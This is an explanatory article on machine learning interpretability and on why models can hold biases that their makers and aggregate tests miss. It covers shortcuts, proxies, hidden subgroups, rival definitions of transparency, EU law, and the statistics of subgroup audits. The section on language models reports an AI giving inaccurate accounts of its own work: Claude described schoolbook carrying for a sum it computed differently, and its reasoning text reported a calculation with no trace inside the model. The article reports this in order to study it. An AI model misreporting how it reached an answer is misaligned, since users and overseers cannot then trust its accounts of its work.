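# Transparency, intelligibility and explanation in machine learning, and the difficulty of knowing which biases a model contains

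## How a trained model comes to contain biases its makers do not know about

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. Developers collect many cases for which they already have the right answer, then run a procedure that adjusts a general-purpose program until its outputs come close to those answers. The adjusted program is called a model. Developers do not write the rules it uses to turn an input into an output. Banks use models to score loan applications, hospitals use them to estimate patients' risks, and chatbots run on them.

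Because the training procedure selects the patterns a model uses, the people who build the model often cannot say what it relies on. Researchers have responded with work on transparency (opening a model's parts to inspection), intelligibility (making a model something a person can understand) and explanation (giving someone an account of why a model produced an output). One motive is bias that nobody put into the model on purpose and that ordinary testing does not reveal. "Most real datasets have hidden biases", according to Microsoft's research project page *Intelligible, Interpretable, and Transparent Machine Learning*, which adds that detecting their effect on a model requires intelligible models. Some researchers do not assume this and look for biases using only a model's inputs and outputs.

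### Training and testing

Take a lender that wants to predict which applicants will repay. It starts from past loans. Each loan is an example, made up of facts about the borrower (income, debts, years in the same job), which researchers call features, and a label recording whether the borrower repaid. The model contains adjustable numbers called weights. In the simplest models the prediction is just one weight times one feature, plus another weight times another feature, as Rich Caruana, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft, explained in a podcast interview for Microsoft Research (2018). Training compares the model's predictions with the labels and changes each weight slightly in the direction that makes the errors smaller, many times over. The quantity it drives down is an average over all n examples:

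average error = (error on example 1 + error on example 2 + … + error on example n) / n

In its basic form, training selects weights only by their average error. It therefore does not distinguish a set of weights that relies on income from one that relies on something no lender would defend, if both give the same average error.

Most current systems use neural networks, which pass the input through layers of nodes joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), early layers in an image model may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. These intermediate features emerge as training adjusts the weights, and nobody codes them by hand.

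A model with enough weights can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers check it on cases that were not in its training data. They usually split the data at random before training, using most of it as the training set and the rest as the test set. They then run an aggregate test, which reports a single figure averaged over the test set, such as the share of loans that the model classified correctly.

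Random splitting catches memorisation, but any pattern that runs through the whole collection turns up in both the training and test data, whether or not it has anything to do with the task. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on test pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned to tell them apart by their position instead of their appearance.

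At least three rules would have passed the original test: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The test score could not have shown which rule the model had learned, and nothing in the training data indicated that the researchers wanted it to use shape. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, could not have taken the position shortcut. But a developer would have to know about the shortcut before choosing a design to block it.

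### Why nobody receives a list of what the model learned

People wrote the rules of 1970s and 1980s expert systems by hand and could read them. Caruana contrasts this with training, which he calls "a statistics engine" that looks for every pattern relevant to the prediction. It turns ten million records into ten million weights. The developers did not know all the regularities in the records beforehand, and training does not produce a list of the ones it used.

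In the Microsoft Research interview, he also divides what models learn into three groups. Much of it is what an expert would hope for, sometimes more precise than any expert could make it. Some of it is new and useful. A small part is patterns that are true of the data but are mistakes given how people will use the model. These patterns cause the trouble, and a better test score won't reveal them, because learning a true pattern improves the score.

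### What "bias" means

Much of the technical literature uses "bias" neutrally, without the everyday implication of a fault. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic shift in a model's decisions caused by the presence or absence of some attribute in the input. By this definition, a loan model that favours people with high incomes is biased, even though that is largely what the lender wants. The ISO/IEC technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) makes the same point about any classification system, which would have to give every input the same label if it treated them all alike.

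Other writers define bias relative to a standard. The philosophers Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define it as deviation from a standard, so the same system can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. A self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh may match how people drive there perfectly and still be biased as a car for the whole United States. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, find this definition too broad, because every crime deviates from a legal standard but not every crime is a bias. They follow the philosopher Thomas Kelly in restricting the word to broken symmetries, where a system treats two things differently that should be treated alike under some relevant standard. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) also measures bias against an intended target, but uses the word without moral judgement,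 which it reserves for "fairness".

The definition that Arcuschin and colleagues use makes it easier to search a model for biases. A tester can change one attribute, leave the rest of the input alone and count how many decisions change, without having to know what the right decisions would have been. But this search also turns up many harmless preferences.

Bias and unfairness are different, and a policy can have either one without the other. ISO/IEC gives the example of a university that hires far more people with relevant qualifications than their share of the population would predict. This policy is biased, but it can be fair as long as the choice of qualifications does not itself discriminate. A policy of rejecting every candidate is unbiased because it treats all candidates the same, but qualified applicants would have good reason to call it unfair.

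### Spurious signals, proxies and subgroups

Unwanted biases often enter through a spurious signal, an input feature that predicts the label in the data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Because photographs of cows usually show grass, a model that detects grass will label most of them correctly but fail on a cow standing on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues also describe the reverse error, in which a network labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. They argued in 2020 that larger datasets do not make such shortcuts disappear. A larger collection of cow photographs would still mostly show cows on grass.

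A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about an attribute the model should not use. ISO/IEC describes a CV-screening program that favours years of continuous service. The program needs no information about anyone's family, but it marks down people returning to work after caring for relatives. Deleting a sensitive column from the data therefore does not remove the information about it in other columns. Danks and London raise a harder case, in which gender is itself a proxy for a trait that is relevant to a job and unobjectionable to use, but very hard to measure. They leave open whether an employer may use gender in that case.

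A subgroup is a set of cases that share one or more attributes, such as women over 60. One of ISO/IEC's examples of harmful bias is the failure of voice assistants to recognise the speech of a subgroup of their users, people with speech impairments. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy could easily miss this failure, because a small subgroup has little effect on the average.

### Language models and their written reasoning

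A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text, roughly one word at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing. This stage, called pre-training, needs no human labels because the next word serves as the label. In post-training, they refine the model, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. Both stages adjust the model's weights, so the model can pick up preferences that the human raters never noticed in themselves, just as a cow detector can learn to rely on the grass in its training images.

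Language models also widen the range of possible biases. The lender in the earlier example chose which features its model would see. If the lender instead gives a language model the whole application and asks for a decision, any detail of the text can change the answer, even the applicant's writing style.

The developers know little about what such a model has learned. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which describes attempts to look inside the company's model Claude, states that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". In one of these studies, the researchers set out to show that Claude writes rhyming verse without planning ahead, but found that it settles on possible rhymes before it starts a line.

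Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube". A model with one worked through the clues in writing, listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as possible answers, and chose the coffee bean.

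A chain of thought is not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, which limits its use for finding biases. Anthropic traced how Claude added 36 and 59 and found two calculations running in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other fixing the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. On a harder problem, the cosine of a large number, Claude's reasoning text sometimes reported a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of inside the model. On an easier problem, a square root, the written steps did match the internal ones. These are a few cases from one company's models, but they show that the text can differ from the process. Arcuschin and colleagues accordingly treat the chain of thought as one more output to examine, not as the truth about the computation.

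### Thinking of a bias, measuring it and judging it

To find out that a model has a harmful bias, people must think of the possible bias, measure it, and judge whether it is wrong for the intended use. Suppose a lender's model approves a smaller share of applications submitted after midnight. Someone first has to wonder whether the hour matters, but nobody at the lender thinks of the time stamp in the record as a fact about the applicant. Once someone does, measuring the effect is routine. An analyst changes the time on a few thousand applications, leaves everything else the same, and counts the decisions that change.

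Judging whether such a pattern is a bias is harder, and more data alone will not settle it. Loan applications made late at night might be associated with fraud, in which case the lender may want to keep the pattern. They might also come from people who work nights, which would make the hour a proxy for occupation. Much of the answer depends on context. ISO/IEC points out that profiling by age can be unacceptable in hiring and essential in choosing a medical treatment. The rest depends on values. Danks and London consider a self-driving car that gives extra weight to its passengers' safety. Some people would call that a moral bias and others would call it appropriate, so any design will look biased to somebody. Waters and Honenberger ask anyone who alleges bias to specify which standard the system breaks, and whether and why breaking it is undesirable in that setting.

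Most tests measure biases that somebody has already chosen to look for. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) closely examines 16 datasets that test language models for unfairness, selected from 137 candidates found in the literature. One large group of datasets uses sentences that differ only in an identity term. WinoBias, for instance, compares "The doctor asked the nurse to help her" with the same sentence ending in "him". The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) covers nine demographic categories. Other datasets let the model continue a text freely, which makes it easier for unexpected biases to appear, but a researcher still has to decide what to count in the output.

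Developers' own reports follow the same pattern. In the system card, or safety document, released with Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, Anthropic assessed bias with tests of political even-handedness, BBQ and an election-integrity benchmark. The election benchmark contains 300 election-related prompts that break the company's usage policy and 300 harmless ones. Sonnet 5 responded safely to all the prompts that broke the policy and refused none of the harmless ones. This perfect score does not measure the effect of any factor that the prompts do not vary.

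Developers have good reasons to start from a list of likely biases. Race, sex and religion have long been grounds for discrimination, and a fixed test lets developers compare models. But a list can omit even fairly obvious candidates. According to *SocioEval* (2026), a framework for testing whether models treat people differently by social class, most existing benchmarks concentrate on race, gender and other demographic traits and leave socioeconomic bias relatively unexplored. Arcuschin and colleagues also observe that existing evaluations typically need predefined categories. They have an interest in saying so, because they offer an automated way of generating candidates, but the datasets that Zhang and colleagues catalogue support their claim.

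Averaging can also hide a bias that an audit tests for. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) measured how far eleven language models shifted their responses when cues about a person's religion, gender or race changed. For one model, UI-TARS, the average shift was 0.263 for religion and 0.193 for race but only 0.043 for gender. A single score averaged across all three would have hidden this difference.

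ISO/IEC warns that checking a system for one source of bias is unlikely to uncover them all. Caruana ran into this problem early in his career, when a colleague's rule-learning program rated asthma as protective in pneumonia patients. He assumed that his own neural network, trained on the same records, had learned the same error, and he thought he could probably remove it. But he told Microsoft Research that he was scared of whatever equally risky errors the network had learned that he had no warning of. A benchmark would not have helped him, because he did not know which errors to test for.

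## How transparency, intelligibility and explanation differ

Caruana's colleague could find the asthma error because the program had produced rules that a person could read. Caruana had just as much access to his own neural network, but all he could see inside it were weights that he couldn't understand.

Transparency in the narrow sense means that people can inspect a system's inner details. Yeung and Weller (2018), in *How is ‘transparency’ understood by legal scholars and the machine learning community?*, report that machine learning researchers increasingly distinguish this from intelligibility, which means that a person can understand why the system produced an output. An explanation differs from both because it can be false. Many authors use the three words in other ways, so a company that promises "transparency" could keep its promise by releasing either a file of weights or a paragraph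 of reasons. These would help someone looking for a hidden bias in very different ways.

### One property without the others

Some developers publish the weights of their neural networks, which lets anyone download and inspect them but does not make the networks intelligible. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) lists neural networks among the models that "usually are not intelligible". A reader can look up any weight and repeat any step of the arithmetic, but no single weight stands for income or age, and each prediction depends on a great many weights at once.

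A small generalized additive model (GAM) is both open and understandable. It predicts by adding up separate curves, one for each feature, so a reader can plot them all and see how much each feature raises or lowers the prediction.

A model can also be simple but secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that people call a model a "black box" either because it is too complicated for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that takes more than 130 factors and that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested after release. She reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts equally well. If a company sold that model but kept the rules secret, it would be a black box to defendants, even though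 any of them could follow the rules if the company published them. Publishing a neural network would not make it understandable.

A language model can give an explanation for its decision without being transparent. Suppose a lender's model rejects an application and writes that the applicant's debts are too high. The applicant has an explanation but knows nothing about the model's parts. The explanation may not describe how the model reached its decision. For example, Claude described adding 36 and 59 by the method taught in school, but its internal calculation was different.

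Transparency can make a model harder to judge. In *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, Vaughan and Wallach describe an experiment in which they and their collaborators asked laypeople to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw it either as a black box or as a formula with visible weights. They first guessed the model's prediction, then saw it and estimated the price themselves. Every group saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

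Participants who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing its predictions. But people who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting a sizable mistake, probably because they had too much information to take in. The participants were not experts, and the task was pricing apartments, so the result may not carry over to a specialist auditing a loan model. It does show that predicting a model's output and catching its errors are separate skills.

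### Lipton's scheme

Much of the literature uses "interpretability" for some or all of these properties. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers routinely called models interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that it covers several distinct ideas. He divided them into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc explanation, which extracts further information from a trained model, often without showing how it works.

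His transparency has three levels:

- **Simulatability** concerns the whole model. A person can take the input and the weights and, in a reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
- **Decomposability** concerns the parts. Each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree corresponds to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".
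- **Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could give such a guarantee for deep neural networks.

Decomposability, he notes, matches what Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, mean by intelligibility, which is that users can understand the contribution of each individual feature. This definition allows a single feature to have a complicated effect, but excludes models in which features interact in complex ways. They rank linear models as the most intelligible, then additive models, then unrestricted models, and reverse that order for accuracy. The intelligibility ranking is their own judgement, since their experiments measured prediction error and did not test whether anybody understood the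 curves showing each feature's effect.

Lipton denies that any type of model is intelligible by nature. A linear model with 10,000 features uses only multiplication and addition, but nobody can hold 10,000 weights in mind. Rudin cites the psychological estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two.

Deep decision trees fail in another way. A decision tree sorts each case by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, where each answer determines the next question. In a full tree with 20 levels, one loan application passes through only 20 questions, which a person could check in a minute or two. But the number of possible end points is

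2 × 2 × … × 2 (20 times) = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576

A reader can therefore trace any single decision without knowing what the tree does across all applicants. For this reason Lipton suggests two measures of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed to reach a single prediction. In his view, a very deep tree or very long list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

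Even a short linear model can mislead. In Lipton's example of a model that predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. If frail people are more likely to get vaccinated and no other feature captures frailty, the vaccination weight will include some of their extra risk, and a reader who can see the weight would still misjudge the effect of vaccination.

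To match a neural network's accuracy, a linear model often needs heavily processed features that mean little to a reader. Neural networks tend to work from raw inputs that people recognise, such as the words of a document. Lipton therefore rejects the blanket claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, and asks anyone who makes it to say which sense of "interpretable" they mean.

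Lipton's other category, post hoc explanation, includes written reasons, pictures of what a network has learned, and comparisons with similar cases ("this tumour looks like these malignant ones"). It also includes local explanations, which describe the model's behaviour around a single input. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output. Lipton warns that changing one pixel may produce a very different map.

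Post hoc explanation is the only kind that people can give of themselves, since nobody can inspect their own brain. Lipton takes this as a reason for caution. Journalists and social scientists have found that crediting admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. He thinks developers who optimise explanations to satisfy an audience could, even unintentionally, produce explanations that are plausible but misleading in the same way.

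### Rival definitions

"Intelligibility" had a different meaning in research on how people use computers. *Intelligibility and Accountability* (Bellotti and Edwards, 2001) discusses systems that sense their surroundings and act on what they infer, such as one that redirects a person's calls as they move around a building. The paper calls such a system intelligible if the system shows its users what it has inferred, how it inferred this and what it is doing as a result. The paper's everyday example is a thermostat. If the room is hot and the dial shows a moderate setting, an occupant who has never looked inside the system can work out that the air conditioning has failed. This sort of intelligibility therefore does not require access to the system's parts.

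Vaughan and Wallach take the word "intelligibility" from Bellotti and Edwards and apply it to machine learning. They call a system intelligible if the people with a stake in it can understand and monitor its behaviour well enough to achieve their goals, so the same system can be intelligible to a developer but not to a loan applicant. They treat intelligibility as one of three components of transparency, alongside keeping records of design choices and being open about how an organisation uses the technology. Under the narrow usage of "transparency", by contrast, a model can be transparent without being intelligible to anyone.

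Rudin's main distinction is between interpretable models and explained ones. An interpretable model has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules, that makes it useful to somebody or keeps it consistent with what experts know about the field. It serves as its own explanation because people can read what it computes. She writes that an "explanation", in the usual technical sense, is a second model that imitates most of a black box's behaviour. She argues that such explanations "must be wrong" somewhere, because if the second model matched the black box perfectly, people could use it instead.

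Explanations can also misdescribe how a model works even when they match its outputs. Rudin considers a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data she has worked with. A second model could imitate it quite accurately with a rule based on race, although the original does not use race as an input. She accuses the news organisation ProPublica of this mistake in its analysis of COMPAS. Her objection concerns how COMPAS works and does not show that it treats racial groups alike, since criminal history could serve as a proxy for race. She proposes calling such imitations "summaries of predictions", which would let people report a racial pattern in the outputs without claiming to know how it arose.

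Rudin's argument works better against explanations that stand in for a whole model than against more limited statements. For example, a lender could establish by rerunning its black-box model that a particular applicant would have got the loan with £5,000 more income. That statement can be exactly true even though it leaves out almost everything else about the model.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, start from the philosophy of science, where an explanation connects the thing to be explained with the facts and laws that account for it. By that standard, they argue, people can already explain neural networks. They discuss an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast tissue density. Someone could list every weight and connection, along with the numbers that encode one image, and deduce the classification from the list. No doctor could use the list,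 but it would still be an explanation, and a bigger network would only make it longer. They conclude that complexity makes a network harder to understand but no less explainable.

What most people want, on this account, is interpretation, which Erasmus and colleagues define as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. They sort the methods along three lines:

- **Total or partial.** A total interpretation changes every part of the explanation, including the statement of what it explains. If the original refers throughout to an unnamed variable *v*, the new version might say "radiologically white tissue" instead. A partial interpretation keeps some parts fixed, for example by giving a simpler account of the same classification.
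- **Global or local.** A local interpretation covers only some of the cases that the original covered. Suppose a network returns the absolute value of a number, so that 3 gives 3 and −3 also gives 3. "It returns the number unchanged" is a correct and simpler account for positive inputs, and false for negative ones.
- **Approximative or isomorphic.** An approximative interpretation replaces the network's function *f*(*x*) with an easier one, *g*(*x*), whose outputs are close. One measure of closeness is the squared difference, (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))², added up over all inputs. An isomorphic interpretation keeps the structure and puts it in a more familiar form, much like translating a sentence into a language the reader knows.

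Researchers can train a decision tree to approximate a network as closely as they like, but Erasmus and colleagues note that accurate copies of useful networks tend to be very large trees. Cutting the tree down makes it readable but less accurate. The isomorphic case also qualifies Rudin's argument that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, the model itself would have been interpretable. Erasmus and colleagues reply in effect that understanding depends partly on presentation, so a person may understand one version of a calculation but not an equivalent one.

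The disagreement is easier to see in one example, a file containing all of a neural network's weights and the complete arithmetic for one decision. The network is transparent in the machine learning usage that Yeung and Weller describe. Lipton would deny this, because nobody can simulate the network or give each part a meaning. Erasmus and colleagues would accept the file as an explanation that still needs interpreting. Rudin would call the network a black box. These authors could agree on every fact about the network and still disagree about whether it is "explainable".

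### Why a good score is not enough

Lipton looks for what people's reasons for wanting interpretable models have in common. Standard tests only compare a model's predictions with the correct labels, so people who also ask for interpretability must care about something those tests do not measure. An employer, for example, wants a hiring program to select productive staff but also to be ethical and legal, and nobody knows how to express ethics as a number for training to maximise. Conditions in the world may also differ from those in the test data. A model that has learned to detect grass rather than cows may fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

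In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) make the related argument that a system needs explaining when people have been unable to write down everything they want from it, a problem they call incompleteness. A clinical program, for instance, might aim to control cholesterol but ignore whether patients will keep to the treatment. Software that sorts post by postal code needs no explanation, because errors have no serious consequences or because long experience has shown that it works.

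Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position may be, but they cannot calculate the effect of a requirement that nobody has stated. Doshi-Velez and Kim give unknown bias as an example of incompleteness, since a developer can protect the groups named in law and still miss "biases that we did not consider a priori". Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside language software, contained gender stereotypes that nobody intended and that researchers noticed only afterwards. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanations are one way to make such gaps visible.

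A score can leave something out, and only experiments can show whether explanations reveal what is missing. Doshi-Velez and Kim say the field has too often relied on "you'll know it when you see it". They propose testing explanations on real users doing real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. Where that is too expensive, researchers can give volunteers a simpler task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation. The cheapest option is to measure something like the size of a decision tree. This involves no people, so its value depends on earlier evidence that smaller trees are easier to understand.

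Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, adds that transparency is often a means to some other end, and that people may be able to pursue that end directly. If self-driving cars passed demanding safety tests and very rarely crashed, he thinks it might make sense to use them without fully understanding them. This argument is strong when testers know what to measure, as they do with crashes, but weaker for a bias that nobody has thought to test for.

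### Transparent to whom

Weller lists eight kinds of transparency, which differ in audience and purpose. A developer wants to debug the system, a regulator wants to trace what went wrong in an accident, and a rejected applicant wants grounds to challenge the decision. He also distinguishes the audience for an explanation from its beneficiary. In his first six kinds, society broadly benefits if the explanation is faithful, meaning it conveys a true understanding and hides nothing important. In the last two, the company running the system gives users an explanation to keep them comfortable or steer them towards a purchase.

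An explanation can have this effect without containing any information. Weller recounts a 1978 study by Langer and colleagues in which researchers asked to jump the queue at a busy library photocopier. When they only asked to use the machine, 60% of people let them. When they added that they were in a rush, 94% did. When they instead added "because I have to make copies", which was no reason to let them go first since everyone in the queue had to make copies, 93% did. If users of software react similarly, their satisfaction with an explanation is poor evidence that it is true.

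Openness can also fail because the audience cannot use what is disclosed. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) draws on Heald's distinction between nominal and effective transparency. An organisation can open all its documents and procedures, but its transparency is only nominal if nobody outside can process them. Published model weights are only nominally transparent to almost everyone, though they could be effectively transparent to a laboratory with the right tools and staff.

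Yeung and Weller write that, for lawyers, an explanation consists of the decision-maker's reasons, including which factors counted and how much. A true explanation may still fail to justify the decision, because the reasons must also be lawful. For example, they must not include factors that the law forbids.

European law uses the same terms, and specifies who must be able to understand the information. Article 12 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to tell people about the use of their data in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", and people facing automated decisions have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice applied these rules in case C-203/22, in which an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The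 court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. For systems classed as high-risk, Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a system's role in certain decisions about them. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's *Article 113*, which sets the dates when its rules apply. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules, including Article 13, now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is outside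 the postponed chapter, so on the wording of Article 113 it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are mostly among those postponed, so it is unclear how far anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

### What each property could reveal about an unknown bias

Suppose again that a lender's model approves a smaller share of applications submitted after midnight, and that nobody has thought to check whether the hour matters. If the model is a neural network and the lender publishes its weights, those weights encode the pattern. Outsiders can run the model as often as they like and trace its internal calculations, and they may suspect things that the lender did not, but access alone does not give them a reason to check the hour.

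A small GAM would help them more. One of its curves would show the effect of the hour, and anybody who plotted all the curves would see the dip after midnight. The reader only has to recognise the dip as odd, which is easier than thinking of it unprompted. Recognising a bias still takes knowledge. A curve for postcode shows how postcode changes the prediction, but only a reader who knows the area will realise that postcode also separates ethnic groups. A bias spread thinly over many features might not make any single curve look strange.

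A local explanation could reveal that the hour affected one applicant's result, if the explanation is faithful and somebody reads it. But it covers only that decision, and the reader might take the effect for a quirk. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesize that people looking for bias need global knowledge of a model's patterns, and that local reasons are more useful for justifying a particular decision.

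A global explanation that approximates the model can also omit a factor that affects few decisions. Suppose the lender's model treats applications differently if they arrive after midnight, as 2% do, and a simpler model matches it except that it ignores the hour. The two models will agree on at least 98% of applications, so the lender could reasonably call the simpler model an accurate explanation, even though it leaves out the hour.

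## Mathematical results: what a good overall score leaves undetermined

A test score is an average, like the 98% agreement between the lender's model and its simpler copy, so it can hide behavior that affects only a few cases. Mathematical results can show how much a good average leaves undetermined. Each result depends on assumptions, though, and some practical methods for finding biases work because those assumptions do not always hold.

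### Averages and small groups

Suppose a lender tests its model on 10,000 past applications. The model gets 3% of 9,600 applications wrong and 30% of the other 400, which come from a subgroup that nobody has singled out:

errors = 9,600 × 0.03 + 400 × 0.30 = 288 + 120 = 408

overall accuracy = (10,000 − 408) / 10,000 = 95.9%

A model that spread the same 408 errors evenly across all cases would also be 95.9% accurate, but it would make about 16 errors in the subgroup instead of 120. Even if the lender's model got all 400 cases in the subgroup wrong, its accuracy would only fall to 93.1%.

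A high overall score does rule out severe failure in large groups, but not in small ones. With 408 errors in total, the model cannot be wrong half the time in any group of more than 816 applications.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues measured this problem in X-ray software. Hidden stratification means that one label covers several distinct kinds of case, and nobody has recorded which is which. They used a measure called AUC to evaluate a neural network that detects collapsed lungs. AUC is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gets 1.0.

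The network's overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist who looked through its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. When the researchers labelled the test images for drains, the AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected the network's performance on patients whom doctors had already treated, rather than on untreated patients, whose lives are at risk.

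They also tested a hip-fracture network with an overall AUC of 0.994. It detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. Only 38 of the 643 fractures in the test set were subtle, so the network missed about four subtle fractures, too few to affect the overall score much.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find such subsets. Doctors can list the subtypes in advance and label the test images, but this only covers subtypes they think of. A reviewer can look through the errors without a list, as the radiologist did, but may not notice a rare pattern. Software can also cluster the images by the network's internal representation of them, and developers can then compare the clusters' error rates. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, against 84% in the low-error cluster. In a set of bone X-rays, 29% of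 the images in the high-error cluster had metal implants, against 26% in the low-error cluster, so developers would not have found the implants by comparing the clusters.

A tester who suspects that a model performs poorly on a subset of cases still needs a record of which cases belong to it, as *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* points out. Hospitals may not keep such records. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), which proposes a method for finding subgroups in medical images without these records, notes that clinically important failures do not always match the information developers have. The recorded attributes may also overlap. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that software for reading mammograms was more likely to miss abnormalities that appeared as distorted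 tissue, even after allowing for breast density, race and age. Checking each attribute separately could have attributed part of that effect to the wrong attribute.

### Biases that appear only in combination

A bias can also disappear from every single-attribute comparison while affecting everybody. In this example, the four groups of applicants are equal in size, and the figures are the shares that a model accepts:

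| | Under 40 | Over 40 | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Women | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares men with women, or younger with older applicants, finds no difference, even though a woman under 40 is only a quarter as likely to be accepted as a man her age.

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give a starker version, in which a model accepts every black man and every white woman and nobody else. They compare this to gerrymandering, where politicians draw electoral districts that each look fair on their own.

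An auditor who checks pairs of attributes will catch both examples, but similar examples can be built with any number of attributes. For instance, there might be three yes-or-no attributes, with equal numbers of people in all eight combinations. If a model accepts 80% of the people who have an odd number of the attributes and 20% of everyone else, the acceptance rate is 50% in every group defined by only one or two of the attributes.

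Differences in real data are unlikely to cancel so exactly, but partial cancellation can still make a gap small enough to go unnoticed. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports experiments in which common methods for making models fair often met their targets on single attributes but missed them substantially on combinations of attributes.

### How many groups, and how many cases

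Twenty yes-or-no attributes have 2²⁰ (about a million) full combinations. If a group's definition can include only some of the attributes, as "self-employed women" does, each attribute has three settings (yes, no or either), so there are 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) groups.

Each comparison also needs enough cases. Suppose a tester wants to detect a five-point difference between two groups whose acceptance rates are near 50%. The usual standards are 5% significance, meaning a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of that size. These standards contribute the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 to the standard formula:

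cases per group ≈ 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

Collecting 1,570 applications for every full combination would take about 1.6 billion applications in total, even if applicants were spread evenly. They never are, and many combinations would have no applicants.

Testing a million groups also produces many false alarms. Comparing each group once at 5% significance would produce about 52,000 of them even if the model were completely unbiased. A stricter threshold could keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but each group would then need about 7,900 cases.

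Some searches are still feasible despite these figures. Twenty attributes give only 40 groups when taken one at a time and 760 when taken in pairs. Large gaps also take far fewer cases to detect than small ones, with a 20-point gap needing only about 100 cases per group. A tester who can run the model on edited applications needs fewer still, because changing one attribute within the same application keeps everything else about the applicant the same.

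### Searching for the worst-treated group

Kearns and colleagues asked whether an auditor could search a huge collection of groups without checking them one by one. They first had to decide how much small groups should count. Nobody can demand equal treatment for every conceivable group, since any imperfect model treats one group badly by definition, namely the people it got wrong. Their measure weights each gap by the size of the group:

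violation = group's share of the population × difference between the group's acceptance rate and the overall rate

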